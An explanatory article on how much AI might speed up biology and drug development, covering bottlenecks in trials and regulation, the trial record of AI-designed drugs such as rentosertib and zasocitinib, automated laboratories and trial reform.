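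Some of these delays can shrink. The bacterium *E. coli*, which laboratories use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes. *Vibrio natriegens*, a species from a salt marsh, divides every 9.4 minutes, so it can complete 20 doublings in about three hours instead of nearly seven. McCarty also suggests copying DNA without living cells. Such changes might save a day or two per experiment, which adds up across thousands of laboratories but is far less than a tenfold gain.

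Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years, but someone who is 80 today won't turn 150 until 2096, so researchers would have to rely on biomarkers, such as blood tests that predict how long a person will live. The problem of predictive validity applies here too, because researchers would need to know how well a biomarker predicts a drug's effect on lifespan. Stored blood from old studies can show which biomarkers are correlated with a long life, but not whether a drug that improves a biomarker also extends life.

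In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (November 2026) considers a scenario in which regulation or a technical plateau stops AI from gaining new kinds of ability, but it still becomes faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable. TsviBT distinguishes tasks that such AI could speed up 10-fold or 100-fold from tasks it might speed up only a little, such as designing new kinds of experiment or understanding a problem conceptually.

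The major discoveries Amodei has in mind depend on conceptual work. If AI makes that work only 1.5 times as fast, a project that is half conceptual gets at most three times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. AI that proves major theorems may well speed up conceptual work more than this, but biologists can't check new ideas with a proof assistant.

### The bottleneck calculation

Faster research shortens only part of a drug's development. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and test in the laboratory, and another eight to go through human trials and regulatory review. If discovery and laboratory testing become ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, but it can't fall below eight unless trials and review also become faster.

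| Change | Years from start to approval | Approved drugs per 100 entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 | 10 |
| The same, and trials and review take half as long | 4.4 | 10 |
| The same, but trials and review take one year | 1.4 | 10 |
| Discovery ten times faster, and twice as many candidates succeed | 8.4 | 20 |

Amodei expects strong drugs to go through trials in about a year, which is why his forecast and those of his critics differ so much. In a decade, researchers could go through the whole process only once if trials took eight years, but seven times if trials took one year, using what they learned from each attempt in the next.

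Developing drugs faster gets them to patients earlier but does not permanently raise the number of new drugs per year. If companies start trials of 500 candidates a year and 10% succeed, they get 50 new drugs a year whether each takes 12 years or eight. That number rises only if companies test more candidates each year or a larger share succeeds.

A higher success rate also saves more money than cheaper discovery. Suppose each candidate costs $50 million to discover and $100 million to test in people, and one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1.5 billion, because the company also pays for nine failures. Free discovery would cut that to $1 billion. Raising the success rate to 15% would save the same amount, and raising it to 20% would cut the cost to $750 million. AI could therefore make each approved drug considerably cheaper to develop without speeding anything up, if it helps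 companies choose better candidates.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Human trials have three main phases. Phase 1 mostly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger population. An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52% of candidates passed phase 1, 29% passed phase 2 and 58% passed phase 3. Regulators approved 91% of those submitted, so about 8% of the candidates that entered trials became approved drugs.

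Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted trial results for drugs from companies that specialise in AI. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 (88%) had passed phase 1, but only four of ten had passed phase 2. If those rates hold and later steps succeed at the usual rate, about 18% of the candidates would become drugs, more than twice the usual share. But ten phase 2 trials are too few to show an improvement, since the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 74%.

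We would expect this pattern if AI has improved molecules more than it has improved our understanding of disease. Chemists have good data on whether a molecule dissolves, reaches the bloodstream or damages the liver, so AI can learn to avoid many of the problems that appear in phase 1. Phase 2 mostly tests whether the drug acts on the right target, and the data on that are much worse. Some of the companies also worked on targets that others had already shown to be fairly safe.

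The individual results are mixed:

| Drug | Disease | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | 259 in phase 2, about 1,800 in phase 3 | Strong benefit in both phases |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease | 71 | Better lung function at the highest dose |
| REC-994 | A disease of blood vessels in the brain | 62 | Safe, but no lasting benefit |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | About 90 | No better than placebo |

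Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target as well as to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because the disease normally gets steadily worse. However, the groups were small, the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlapped, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

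The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger, but AI contributed less to its design. Nimbus and Schrödinger used simulations of how molecules bind, along with machine learning, to design it for a target that other companies were already pursuing. In December 2025, Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported that more than half of the patients who took it in phase 3 trials had at least 90% less psoriasis after 16 weeks. This shows that computers can help design a very good molecule for a known target. Finding a new target is harder, as shown by the failure of BEN-2293, whose target BenevolentAI chose with AI.

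### Automated laboratories

Robots could run many more experiments than people do. A robot that runs all week works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that scientists who build automated laboratories want robots to take over the most laborious tasks. In February 2026 Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to its robotic laboratory, and the model proposed experiments, received the results and proposed more. The system cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

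That is a useful gain, but it came from a problem with a quick, clear measurement. Many experiments are harder to automate. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing at his London laboratory. His team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people still have to step in when the machines go wrong.

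AI assistants can also take over work that needs no laboratory. Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* describes Biomni, which Stanford scientists built because biomedical data were growing exponentially while discovery was getting slower and more expensive. Such an assistant can search far more papers and databases than a person. But Scannell and Bosley's reasoning implies that more experiments and faster analysis will not produce many more drugs unless the experiments predict what happens in people.

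Automated laboratories could help most by improving those predictions. Researchers could use robots to test many kinds of tissue model against the known results of past drugs and keep the models that predict best, instead of testing more compounds on the same cells. Amodei hopes that AI will lead to more accurate animal and cell models, so he and Scannell largely agree about what is needed, but they differ over how soon AI can supply it. Past trials offer a limited number of results to learn from, and new results arrive only as fast as companies finish more trials.

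### Trial reform

Some trials could be much faster without any new science. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors tested several COVID treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, using short forms and existing health records. The trial began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Testing several drugs against a shared placebo group also reduces the number of patients needed. Five separate trials with 1,000 people in each group need 10,000 people, but a single trial of all five drugs with one placebo group needs only 6,000.

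In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a decision within one to two months of applying instead of the usual 10 to 12, which would shorten a 12-year process by less than a year. That November it described a new route to approval for personalised treatments like KJ Muldoon's, in which successful results in a few patients can support approval if the biological cause of the disease is clear. This could matter much more for gene editing than faster decisions, because companies can't run a large trial of a treatment designed for one person.

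But reforms also need staff to carry them out. The FDA lost many employees in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A shortage of reviewers would matter even more if AI produced many more candidates.

Trial participants are also in short supply. Joseph Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. If AI produced ten times as many cancer drugs worth testing, and trials stayed the same size, companies would need to recruit about 70% of patients. They could need fewer if the drugs worked better, or if laboratory tests could rule out most of the candidates first.
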